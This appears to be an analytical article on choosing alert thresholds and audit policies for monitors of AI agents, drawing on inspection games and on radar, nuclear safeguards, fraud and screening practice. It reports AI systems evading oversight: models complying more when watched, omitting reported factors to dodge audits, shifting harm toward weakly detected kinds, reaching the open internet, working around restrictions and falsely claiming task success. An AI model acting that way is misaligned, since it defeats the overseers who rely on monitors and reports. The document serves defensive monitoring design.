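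Planting known cases may also help reviewers notice real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added 50 test images with known targets to 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a target. People then found more of the targets in the ordinary images. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the test images mainly helped people find the kind that appeared in them more often. Ten planted trajectories a day would raise the share of harmful ones in the running example's queue from 1.3% to 3.3%, but they may not help reviewers much with kinds of harm that the operator didn't think to include.

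Immediate feedback on every audit could worsen the rarity effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after each image whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept reminding them that targets were rare. Becker and colleagues concluded that their test images worked by making targets seem more common, not by providing feedback.

Another option is to have two auditors read each flagged trajectory. Under the fatigue formula, the best number of flags would then be about 110 a day. If the auditors' errors were independent and only one of them had to recognise the harm, the team would catch 39% of all harm, compared with 34% when one auditor reads each flag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than double reading at improving detection. Becker and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether double reading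 reduces the rarity effect. Two auditors who read the same misleading summary may overlook the same harm, in which case the second reading adds little.

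## Allowing for a monitored system that reacts to the threshold

The thresholds so far are based on the assumption that the company's agents produce ten harmful trajectories a day wherever the operator sets the threshold. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but it fails if whoever causes the harm considers the risk of detection, as an AI system or a user seeking help with a crime might. The amount of harm then depends on the threshold.

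Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, starting with arms control. Their inspection games model an inspector with limited resources and another party that may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the theory as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, the field that produced the Neyman-Pearson rule.

### When breaking the rules stops paying

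Suppose a violation brings a gain G if nobody detects it and a penalty P if somebody does, while obeying the rules brings nothing. If D is the chance of detection, a violation is worth on average

(1 − D) × G − D × P.

This falls as D rises, and reaches zero at

D = G / (G + P).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, violating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 10%. If the penalty only equals the gain, the chance has to reach 50%. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this condition for a state that has signed an arms-control treaty. In some models, such as the one in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (van Binsbergen and Marx, 2007), the violator keeps the gain even when caught and also incurs the penalty. The critical chance is then the gain divided by the penalty, so a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10 also give 10%.

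In the running example, D is recall times the audit catch rate, which comes to 33% with a threshold of 2.58 and a catch rate of 50%. That is enough to deter anyone whose penalty is more than about twice the gain.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they also harm parties that comply. If each false alarm reduces the monitored party's payoff by F, Avenhaus's model implies that the detection probability D must be at least (G + F × FPR) / (G + P) to deter a violation. With G = 1, P = 9 and F = 2, an FPR of 0.5% raises the required D only from 10% to 10.1%, but an FPR of 10% raises it to 12%.

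### Why inspectors choose at random

Suppose an inspector decides each day whether audits are worth the effort. If the inspector audits everything, nobody breaks the rules and the audits are wasted. If the inspector then stops, breaking the rules becomes worthwhile again, and so does auditing. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random, each at the rate that leaves the other side equally well off with either choice.

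With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the inspector audits 10% of cases. If an audit costs c and always prevents a loss of L when it finds a violation, the inspector is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when a share c / L of cases are violations. This share is the same as the cutoff from the expected-cost rule. For a $50 audit and a $5,000 loss, it is 1%.

The violation rate, c / L, doesn't depend on the penalty. Raising the penalty from 9 to 19 leaves the violation rate at 1% because the inspector responds by halving the audit rate to 5%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for AI training, where one model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers.

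An inspector can do better by committing to an audit rate. If the inspector announces a rate just above 10% and keeps to it even when audits find nothing, any violation leaves the violator worse off on average. In one version of Avenhaus's game, the inspector announces a false-alarm rate, which amounts to announcing a threshold. The best choice is the lowest rate that deters violations, since a higher one only adds false alarms. For an AI company, commitment would mean paying auditors through months in which they find nothing, which managers may find hard to justify.

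Avenhaus also applies the theory to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger is indifferent between paying and not paying when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, and the real figures roughly matched this. The model also predicts that fines exactly cover the cost of inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that regular fare dodgers recognise the inspectors, so the checks are not random.

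### The threshold that deters and the cheapest threshold

Suppose again that an audit costs $50, a miss costs $5,000, auditors recognise half the harm they read, and ten trajectories a day are harmful. The expected-cost rule then gives a cutoff of 2% and a threshold of 3.27. Each day, the audits cost about $2,900 and the harm that gets through costs about $40,200, for a total of about $43,000.

Now suppose all ten come from people who would stop if violations did them more harm than good. The table shows how the threshold at which they would stop depends on the penalty.

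| Penalty / gain | Detection needed | Recall needed | Threshold | False flags per day | Audit cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 3.84 | 6 | $300 |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 3.25 | 57 | $2,900 |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 2.57 | 510 | $25,500 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 80% | 2.16 | 1,550 | $77,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | none | – | – |

If the penalty is nine times the gain, a threshold of 3.27 stops the harm but wastes nearly 50 audits a day. If it is four times the gain, the same threshold gives a 19.6% chance of detection, just short of the 20% needed, and all ten violations go ahead. Lowering the threshold by 0.02 would stop them and add about four false flags a day. If the penalty is twice the gain, the loss from deterrence is still smaller than the loss from the harm, although deterrence takes slightly more than the 500 available audits. At 1.5 times, the loss from deterrence is larger, and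 the operator should go back to the ordinary cost rule.

Real users differ in what they stand to gain, so harm would fall gradually as the operator lowered the threshold. The operator can still set the threshold too high or too low by treating the ten a day as fixed. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, found that ordinary decision theory frequently makes fraud detectors too sensitive or not sensitive enough, and that firms facing strategic users usually have lower costs with game theory. Decision theory does as well or better when the firm and the user act simultaneously and the two methods give similar settings. It is also easier to apply, because the firm has to estimate how common fraud is rather than each user's gains and penalties.

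Van Binsbergen and Marx correct part of the reasoning behind this result and argue that decision analysis can handle many such problems if the analyst models how the other side will respond. This seems right. An operator can keep the expected-cost rule and replace the fixed ten a day with an estimate of the harm that would occur at each threshold.

A weak monitor can increase harm. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* shows that a detector deters hackers only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. A detector below that value sustains hacking, and the firm would be better off without the detector.

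The running example shows how this can happen when auditors are perfect but make no commitment. With no monitor, 1% of trajectories are violations, as calculated above. If a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter violations, a monitor with 66% recall lets auditors deter them by examining only some of the flagged trajectories. Violations then make up 1% of flagged trajectories, and since a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 133, only about 1 in 13,000 of all trajectories is a violation. If deterrence requires an 80% chance of detection, examining flagged trajectories isn't enough, so auditors must also examine unflagged ones. Violations then make up 1% of unflagged trajectories and about 3% of all trajectories. To hold the rate there, auditors would have to read about 41% of unflagged trajectories, far more than 14 people can.

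Auditing more than is needed to deter cheating also has drawbacks. In a simulation of 120,000 people, half of them qualified, *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) found that accuracy and welfare peaked at the lowest audit rate that kept cheats out. Above that rate, audits deterred no more cheats, and false positives began to deter qualified people.

### Predictable audits

If staff audit only the 500 highest-scoring trajectories each day, they never audit one below the cutoff. This is the best use of their time if the monitored system doesn't react to the cutoff. If it does, researchers usually recommend choosing audits partly at random.

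*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that checks whether employees had good reason to open patients' records. The hospital chooses a probability of auditing each kind of access and a level of punishment. Harsh punishment counts against the hospital because it creates a fearful workplace. The model assumes that the employee knows the probabilities, since security should not depend on secrecy. The paper gives an efficient method for finding a policy as close to the best one as desired.

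Under such a policy, violations that offer larger gains need more audits. With a penalty of 9, violations that bring gains of 1, 3 and 9 require detection rates of 10%, 25% and 50%, respectively. An operator could therefore use a lower threshold for activities that offer the largest gains. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* extends the model to several auditors who can each examine only certain cases, such as a manager who reviews only direct reports.

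*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested random audits on 28 days of access records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which averaged about 420 alerts a day across seven types. The policy chose the order of alert types at random and capped the audits spent on each type. With 90 audits a day, less than a quarter of the alerts, it deterred every violator in the model. Always starting with the most serious type did very badly, because violators could predict which alerts nobody would read. The researchers chose the model's gains and penalties themselves, so the study supports randomising more strongly than any particular audit budget.

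Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, trained a randomised policy that also depended on which alerts were waiting. On network intrusions, it did 50% better than dividing audits evenly among alert types. Dividing them evenly did much better than following the detection software's built-in priorities.

At the running example's volume, though, purely random audits are a weak deterrent. The table assumes that auditors recognise half the harm they read.

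| Audits | Chance of detecting a harmful trajectory in the group | Penalty / gain needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Everything scoring 2.58 or more | 33% of all harmful trajectories | 2 |
| 500 at random from all traffic | 0.25% | 400 |
| 50 at random from scores of 1.58 to 2.58 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 50 at random from all traffic | 0.025% | 4,000 |

An operator who wants to deter violations should therefore use most audits on high-scoring traffic and give lower-scoring traffic a small chance of being audited. As with random audits for measuring misses, most of these lower-score audits can sample traffic just below the threshold, but a few audits should sample from all traffic.

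Those few matter most if the audit rate depends on something the monitored system writes, such as an explanation of its own actions. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied audits of the factors a model reports as influencing its answer. When reporting more factors led to more audits, a simulated rational agent left some out. A minimum audit rate that didn't depend on the report restored truthful reporting. Five language models also shifted toward leaving factors out when audits depended on their reports, though the researchers treat this only as evidence of the effect's direction.

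### Repeated attempts

Someone who tries repeatedly gives the auditors more chances. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, consider an attack on several computers, which stays hidden only if every computer's detector misses it. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is the product of the miss rates. Repeated attempts on one system work the same way. With a recall of 66% and an audit catch rate of 50%, each attempt has a 33% chance of detection, so

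chance of detecting at least one of three = 1 − 0.67³ = 70%.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because similar attempts tend to get similar scores. If the monitor gives every attempt the same score, it flags all three or none. The auditors then get three chances to catch an attempt in 66% of cases and none in the rest, so the probability of catching at least one falls to 0.66 × (1 − 0.5³), or 58%. If the auditors also repeat their own mistakes, further attempts don't raise this probability.

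| What varies between attempts | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's and auditors' judgements | 33% | 70% | 98% |
| Only auditors' judgements | 33% | 58% | 66% |
| Neither | 33% | 33% | 33% |

An operator can find the closest row by running the same harmful test task several times and counting how often the monitor and auditors miss every run.

The 70% is useful when each attempt does limited damage and one detection is enough to expose the problem. If a single model produces all ten harmful trajectories in a day, detecting one may lead the company to retrain or withdraw the model, which would also stop the others.

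The figure is irrelevant if the first success is irreversible, such as a leak of customer data. The first attempt has a 67% chance of going undetected, and detecting a later one doesn't undo the damage. Blocking harmful actions before they run helps less if the agent can keep retrying. To keep the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds below 1%, the operator would have to block each attempt with a probability of about 99.7%. For irreversible harm, the operator should therefore judge a threshold by the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

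### Whether deterrence works on AI systems

A penalty deters only someone who wants to avoid it and thinks they could be caught. Many human users fit this description, although losing a free account may be a small penalty. It is much less clear what would count as a penalty for an AI system, or whether the system would act to avoid it.

Some evidence suggests that AI behaviour can depend on oversight. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes models that comply more when a scenario includes monitoring. Their stated reasons for complying are the reviewer and the consequences. They stated and acted on the idea that the scenario might be a test in under 0.2% of episodes. But the researchers had specially trained these models, so the result shows that training can produce such behaviour and provides little evidence of how common it is.

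Training can also make a system react to a threshold without reasoning about it. If a developer penalises flagged behaviour during training, the model may learn to avoid harm, or it may learn harmful behaviour that the monitor doesn't flag. To reduce the second risk, Agarwal and colleagues train the auditor alongside the model and keep adjusting the rewards for both. In their experiments with a small model, this reduced false answers on programming tasks by up to 52%.

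Other evidence suggests that language models respond poorly to penalties. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people chose how many tokens to contribute and could punish one another. Allowing punishment raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some of the models mostly punished generous players, which might partly explain this, but the largest effect of punishment was still negative or close to zero at every model size tested.

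Language models can also be poor strategists. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), researchers told a model acting as a merchant to lie only as much as a reputation system would tolerate. It lied far more than that, and its reputation collapsed. A perfectly rational merchant would have done better, so the result may not hold for more capable models.

Many failures involve no strategy. An agent may mistakenly treat a dangerous action as approved by the user, as Claude Code's classifier often did. It then has no reason to avoid an audit, so a higher chance of detection would not change what it does.

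Harm can shift towards whatever the monitor detects least well because a user experiments, a model reasons about oversight, or training favours behaviour that escapes flags. An operator therefore has reason to plan for the worst case without assuming that penalties deter AI systems. But it seems unwise to raise a threshold on the grounds that game theory predicts a lower detection rate will be enough to deter them.

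Average recall can hide this risk. Suppose there are ten harmful trajectories a day, eight of a common kind with 80% recall and two of a rarer kind with 10% recall. Average recall is 66%, so the monitor will flag 6.6 a day if the failures are unintentional. If the system shifted all ten to the rarer kind, the monitor would flag only one. With an audit catch rate of 50%, each trajectory would then have a 5% chance of being detected, and deterrence would require a penalty 19 times the gain.

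An operator who sees merit in both views can weight them by harm. If one harmful trajectory in ten is strategic and each does the same damage, expected recall is 0.9 × 66% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 60%. If each strategic trajectory does ten times as much damage as each of the others, the monitor flags only about 37% of the total harm.

A policy designed for a strategic opponent may still work well against a simple one. Tong, Laszka and colleagues also tested their policy against attackers who spread their efforts evenly or went for the most damaging attacks, and it still did better than the alternatives on network intrusions. Preparing by lowering the threshold, however, produces many false flags. To flag half of the rarer kind of harm, the operator in the example would need a threshold of about 1.29, which produces about 9,800 false flags a day. A separate monitor trained on that kind of harm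 would probably produce fewer, but the operator would need to have examples of it already.

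## How AI monitoring and older detection fields set thresholds

Published flag rates for AI monitors range from 20% of harmless activity in research tests to less than 0.01% of all activity in OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. Radar engineers, nuclear inspectors, banks and cancer-screening programmes have used thresholds for decades, and their false-positive rates vary even more. Most of the variation comes from what each field counts as an item, how many items it has to check and what happens after a flag.

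### Published operating points for AI monitors

Research papers tend to report recall at fairly high FPRs. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money. Its detector had a recall of 26% when allowed to flag 1% of legitimate sessions, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. *StepShield* (2026) tests how early a monitor detects that an agent has gone rogue. Its best monitor was a language model with a recall of 95% at an FPR of 5.6%.

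Deployed systems usually run at lower false positive rates (FPRs). *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic runs on Claude's conversations. After each response, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At an FPR of 1%, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

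These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they differ from recall as defined here. A harmful conversation that both monitors miss doesn't count as a miss, and one that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so some of its "false positives" may well be correct detections.

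A monitor that blocks users needs an even lower alarm rate. The comparison experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the real ChatGPT conversations in the WildChat dataset.

Anthropic has also searched past records. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company flagged about 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts for closer review and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. People would need about 1.5 million hours to read the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each, so software presumably did most of the closer review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a review of about 133 million contractor exchanges from a period when the company's bioweapon classifiers were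 off. That review flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges.

| Monitor | Use | Share flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Commerce Bench*, loosest limit | research | 20% of legitimate sessions | 69% |
| Pramod and colleagues, split-up requests | research | at most 10% of harmless trajectories | 94% |
| *StepShield*, best monitor | research | 5.6% of harmless cases | 95% |
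| Anthropic's transcript search | one-off search | 1.9% of all transcripts | – |
| *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tightest limit | research | 1% of legitimate sessions | 26% |
| Anthropic's self-assessment | deployed | 1% of harmless conversations | 78% of a stronger classifier's flags |
| Claude Code's auto mode | deployed | 0.4% of harmless tool calls | 83% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | research | 0.1% of real users' conversations | – |
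| OpenAI's coding-agent monitor | deployed | at most 0.01% of all trajectories | – |

The units differ, so auto mode's rate per tool call, for example, can't be compared directly with the rates per trajectory.

The reported rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a system that can allow a request, deny it or refer it to a person. If referrals and denials both count as flags, recall is 94.8% and the FPR is 11.7%. If only denials count, recall is 0.8% and the FPR is 1.5%, so the system denies a larger share of harmless requests than of harmful ones. The system refers 68.5% of the test traffic to a person, which would rule it out for most deployments, according to the paper. But the figures imply that about 70% of the test traffic was harmful. If almost all traffic were harmless, the system would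 refer only about 10% of it.

Other systems set a separate threshold for each action the monitor can trigger. *Agentic Commerce Bench* allows its detector to flag up to 10% of legitimate sessions but to block only 1%. Flagging stayed within its limit in all three runs, but blocking exceeded its limit in two, at 1.5% and 1.9%, because many legitimate sessions tied at the highest score. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to reduce computation. Their probe classifies the clear cases, and prompts that score between the thresholds go to a language model.

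### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The main monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was then among the company's most capable models and read the whole trajectory, including the agent's reasoning and every tool call. OpenAI also checked each trajectory several times with different monitors, some of them older models. The more severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

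Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. If "tens of millions" means at least ten million, it raised at most about 1 alert per 10,000 trajectories and reviewed at least 67,000 trajectories a day, close to the running example's 100,000. OpenAI's staff received only about seven of these alerts a day, few enough that four people could divide them up and spend three hours on each.

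Some of the alerts were for attempts to upload files to the public internet or work around restrictions in other ways. OpenAI attributed them mostly to agents that were too eager to finish a task, and had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

This alert rate is an upper limit on how often the monitor raised a false alarm of that severity. It doesn't measure recall. If the operator in the running example wanted an FPR of 0.01%, the threshold would be 3.72 and the monitor would catch only 24% of harmful trajectories. OpenAI's monitor may separate harmful from harmless work much better than the one in the example. OpenAI's published evidence on misses was that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own. This is a fairly weak test because employees are least likely to notice harm that an agent conceals.

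The monitor also did not cover slightly under 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. In ten million trajectories, 0.1% is 10,000, or ten times the number of alerts, so a small gap in coverage could matter more than a small change in the threshold.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with more stages. Probes check the model's internal activations, a language model reviews the activity, an investigative agent follows up, and an automated investigation comes before any human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. The operator has to choose a threshold for each stage, and only the last threshold depends directly on how many cases people can handle.

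### Simple detectors and model judges at the same flag rate

An operator with a fixed audit budget needs to know how much harm each monitor finds with the same number of flags. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) made this comparison for false success, where an agent tells the user that it has completed a task but hasn't. For example, an airline agent might confirm a refund that the database has no record of.

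Advani found 616 false successes among 9,876 customer-service trajectories. He trained simple detectors on the frequencies of words and word pairs, and compared them with five language models that judged whether the agent had completed the task. The table compares a detector based on decision trees with the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Share flagged | Detector recall | Detector precision | Judge recall | Judge precision |
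|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

Advani concludes that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the judge for the same amount of human review. This overstates the detector's advantage, because the two test sets contained different shares of false successes. That share equals the flag rate times precision, divided by recall, and is about 7% for the detector's test set and 45% for the judge's. If 45% of cases are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of cases can find only 22% of the false successes. Recalculating the judge's results for a 7% share reduces the detector's advantage to roughly three to seven times.

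The detector's recall may also be lower on new tasks. The recall figure is consistent with an AUC of 0.94, which the detector achieved when the same tasks could appear in both training and test data. On tasks outside the training data, its AUC was 0.83. If the scores followed bell curves, an AUC of 0.83 would give a recall of about 45% at a 10% flag rate, still around three times the judge's.

The judges did badly because they took confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished. Their best AUC was 0.64, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. All five judges are now old models, so current ones may do better. The detector ran over 3,000 times faster, but it learned vocabulary specific to one business. Its AUC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. A simpler version reached 0.79 to 0.83 after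 training on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new business. An operator can probably collect that many examples of false success, but perhaps not of deliberate sabotage.

### Radar

A radar divides the area it searches into cells and decides for each one whether the echo is strong enough to be a target. Engineers choose an FPR per cell, often around one in a million, and the radar adjusts its threshold to keep the rate constant. They call this constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detection. In the standard version, the radar averages the echo power in N nearby cells and multiplies that average by

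N × (FPR^(−1/N) − 1).

The formula assumes that noise power has an exponential distribution. With 16 nearby cells and an FPR of one in a million, the threshold is about 22 times the average. If the engineers knew the noise level exactly, a threshold of 14 times that level would be enough, so estimating it from 16 cells makes the radar less sensitive. But noise changes with weather and terrain. If rain made the noise ten times stronger, a fixed threshold at 14 times the old level would flag about 25% of empty cells.

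An AI operator who sets each day's threshold from the previous day's scores uses much the same method, and can have the same problem when the sample includes real targets. Suppose one of the 16 nearby cells contains an aircraft whose echo is 100 times as strong as the noise. The threshold then rises from 22 to about 158 times the noise, which can hide a second, smaller aircraft. Radar engineers therefore leave the cells right next to the one they are testing out of the sample, and some designs also discard the strongest of the other cells.

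### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. At plants that process plutonium in bulk, it compares the amount that should be present with the amount measured. The two never match exactly because measurements are imprecise. The IAEA normally plans for an FPR of 5% or less and typically aims for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, roughly enough plutonium for one bomb.

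If the measurement error has a standard deviation σ, an FPR of 5% requires a threshold of 1.64σ. A loss then has to be at least 2.93σ to be detected 90% of the time:

detectable loss = (1.64 + 1.28) × σ ≈ 2.93σ.

For a loss of 8 kg, σ can be at most 2.7 kg. A plant that handles 1,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1% has a σ of 10 kg, so the inspectors would have only a 20% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss. To raise that chance to 90% by changing the threshold alone, they would have to accept an FPR of 68%. Better measurements, cameras and seals are more practical.

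More frequent checks can also help, but each one is another chance of a false alarm. If inspectors checked an honest plant every month with a false positive rate of 5%, they would have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the monthly false positive rate would have to be about 0.4%.

### Card fraud and cancer screening

Banks face a problem closer to an AI operator's, since they have a huge number of transactions, few frauds and a limited number of investigators. In one widely used public dataset, 492 of 284,807 card transactions were fraudulent, or 0.17%. Researchers often assume that investigators can check 100 cards a day, so they measure a detector's precision on the 100 most suspicious cards. They count cards rather than transactions because an investigator who contacts a customer can check all the recent payments at once.

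When the number of checks is fixed, the detector with the highest precision also catches the most fraud. But precision is hard to interpret without knowing how much fraud there was. In the running example, with ten harmful trajectories and 500 audits a day, even a perfect monitor would have a precision of 2%, so the monitor's 1.3% is about two thirds of the maximum.

Breast screening programmes usually measure the share of women called back for more tests. The American College of Radiology treats 5–12% as acceptable, while European guidelines recommend less than 5% for women who have had an earlier screening. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and radiologists find 85% of the cases, then at a call-back rate of 10%, about 4% of the women called back have cancer. At a call-back rate of 4%, about 11% do. Radiologists don't apply a numerical threshold to each image, so programmes track these rates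 and give the radiologists feedback.

In bowel-cancer screening, the threshold is the amount of blood in a stool sample that leads to a colonoscopy. The Dutch programme began in 2014 with a threshold of 15 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool. It raised the threshold to 47 later that year because more people than expected took part and tested positive, and hospitals couldn't carry out enough colonoscopies. England's programme switched to this kind of test in 2019, with a threshold of 120. Both countries had to fit the threshold to the number of colonoscopies available, as an AI operator has to fit it to the audit budget.

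### Whether to state a prevalence

Screening programmes and banks can state a prevalence because most of what they miss comes to light later, when women develop symptoms between screenings or customers report payments they didn't make. Radar engineers have no single figure for the share of cells that contain an aircraft. The IAEA would have to estimate the probability that a member state is cheating, and that estimate would be hard to justify and even harder to publish. An AI operator is closer to the IAEA's position, since an agent's hidden sabotage may never be reported.

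AI researchers disagree about whether to assume a prevalence. Pramod and colleagues leave out measures that depend on it. *StepShield* calculates that 60% of its best monitor's alerts would be correct at a prevalence of 8.1%, the share in its test set, which it describes as realistic. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, 0.17% of the monitor's alerts would be correct.

A prevalence of 8.1% seems far too high for ordinary traffic. If 8.1% of ten million OpenAI trajectories had been harmful, the company's 1,000 moderate alerts would have covered about one in 800 of them. The two sources define harm differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

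Precision is still worth reporting, because auditors can use it to work out how many false flags they will read for each true one. Researchers can calculate it at several prevalences, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

### One threshold or a range

Gao objects to the AUC because it averages over thresholds that nobody will use and ignores the cost of intervening. This objection is reasonable for an operator choosing a threshold. Researchers who use the AUC, or the partial area described earlier, are comparing monitors for many possible operators and usually don't know who will use their monitor or how many audits that operator can run, so their choice is reasonable too.

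The main dispute is over which range of false positive rates (FPRs) to use. Reporting a few separate operating points is more useful than averaging up to an FPR of 20%. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, which reports results at four FPR budgets, doubling the limit from 5% to 10% gained nothing, and an average would hide this. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studies monitors that check whether a security-testing agent stays within its authorised targets. It recommends two operating points instead of the one with the highest F1. One keeps recall high at low cost, and the other raises recall as far as possible before precision drops sharply. It recommends these because a miss lets a violation go ahead, while a false flag takes up a person's attention and may contribute to approval fatigue.

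Radar engineers commonly fix the FPR and plot the chance of detection against the strength of the target's echo. In the running example, with an FPR of 0.5%, recall is 28% when harmful trajectories score an average of two standard deviations above harmless ones, 66% when they score three above and 92% when they score four above. AI researchers could similarly report recall for obvious and subtle harm at the same FPR, so that operators could see what kind of harm a threshold is likely to miss.

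### Flags or harm found per audit

Most AI studies count a harmful item as caught once the monitor flags it. Screening programmes count cancers that a biopsy confirms, and banks count frauds that an investigator or customer confirms. The difference arises partly because the builders of an AI benchmark already know which items are harmful, whereas a bank has to investigate to find out.

Among deployed monitors, the one with the higher recall can lead auditors to find less harm. Suppose one monitor has a recall of 66% and its auditors recognise half the harm they read. A second has a recall of 60% but explains its flags better, so its auditors recognise 70%. With ten harmful trajectories a day, auditors find 3.3 with the first monitor and 4.2 with the second. Anthropic's self-assessment adds a one-sentence explanation to each result. The explanation might help a reviewer find the harm or lead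 them to repeat the model's mistake, and we can't tell which by counting flags.

Researchers have practical reasons to count flags. Auditing 500 trajectories by hand takes about 83 hours per monitor, and the results depend on the auditors, so laboratories can't easily compare their findings. An operator already pays for audits and has only one team to consider, so harm found per audit is the better measure for them, provided that the auditors also receive some known harmful cases so the operator can measure how much they miss.

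### Whether a low FPR means 10% or 0.01%

The same FPR can produce a trivial workload in one field and an impossible one in another. The volumes in this table are illustrative.

| Field | Item judged | FPR | Items judged | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | cell | 0.0001% | 1 million a second | 1 a second |
| Nuclear safeguards | yearly balance of one plant | 5% | 10 a year | 1 every two years |
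| Breast screening | woman | 4% | 100 a day | 4 a day |
| AI monitor, research cap | trajectory | 10% | 100,000 a day | 10,000 a day |
| AI monitor, OpenAI's alert rate | trajectory | 0.01% | 100,000 a day | 10 a day |

The radar has by far the lowest FPR but produces the most false flags. Its operators can tolerate them because tracking software usually requires several detections in a row before it shows a target. The IAEA can accept a 5% FPR because it makes few of these comparisons and can investigate each discrepancy.

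The acceptable FPR also depends on what happens after a flag. An FPR of 10% may be fine for a low-compute filter in front of a second model, while 0.1% may be too high for a classifier that refuses users' requests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise treats monitoring after the fact separately from classifiers that block actions. Most of the apparent disagreement about what counts as a low FPR therefore comes from differences in volume and in the response to a flag.

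It is still disputed whether recall at an FPR of 10% is good evidence about a monitor that will run at 0.01%. The running example's monitor catches 96% of harm at 10% but only 24% at 0.01%. The second monitor described earlier, which gives very high scores to 80% of harmful trajectories and can't distinguish the rest from harmless ones, catches 82% at 10% and 80% at 0.01%. A test at 10% would therefore favor the first monitor, even though the second catches more than three times as much harm at 0.01%.

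Researchers who use a 10% false positive rate (FPR) can reply that many monitors have no usable threshold at lower rates, and that their own test sets are too small to measure those rates. Showing with 95% confidence that an FPR is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless examples, none of them flagged. Pramod and colleagues had 583 harmless trajectories for split-up requests. An operator collects that many in minutes, so it can set a much stricter threshold on its own traffic and test how many known harmful trajectories still exceed it.
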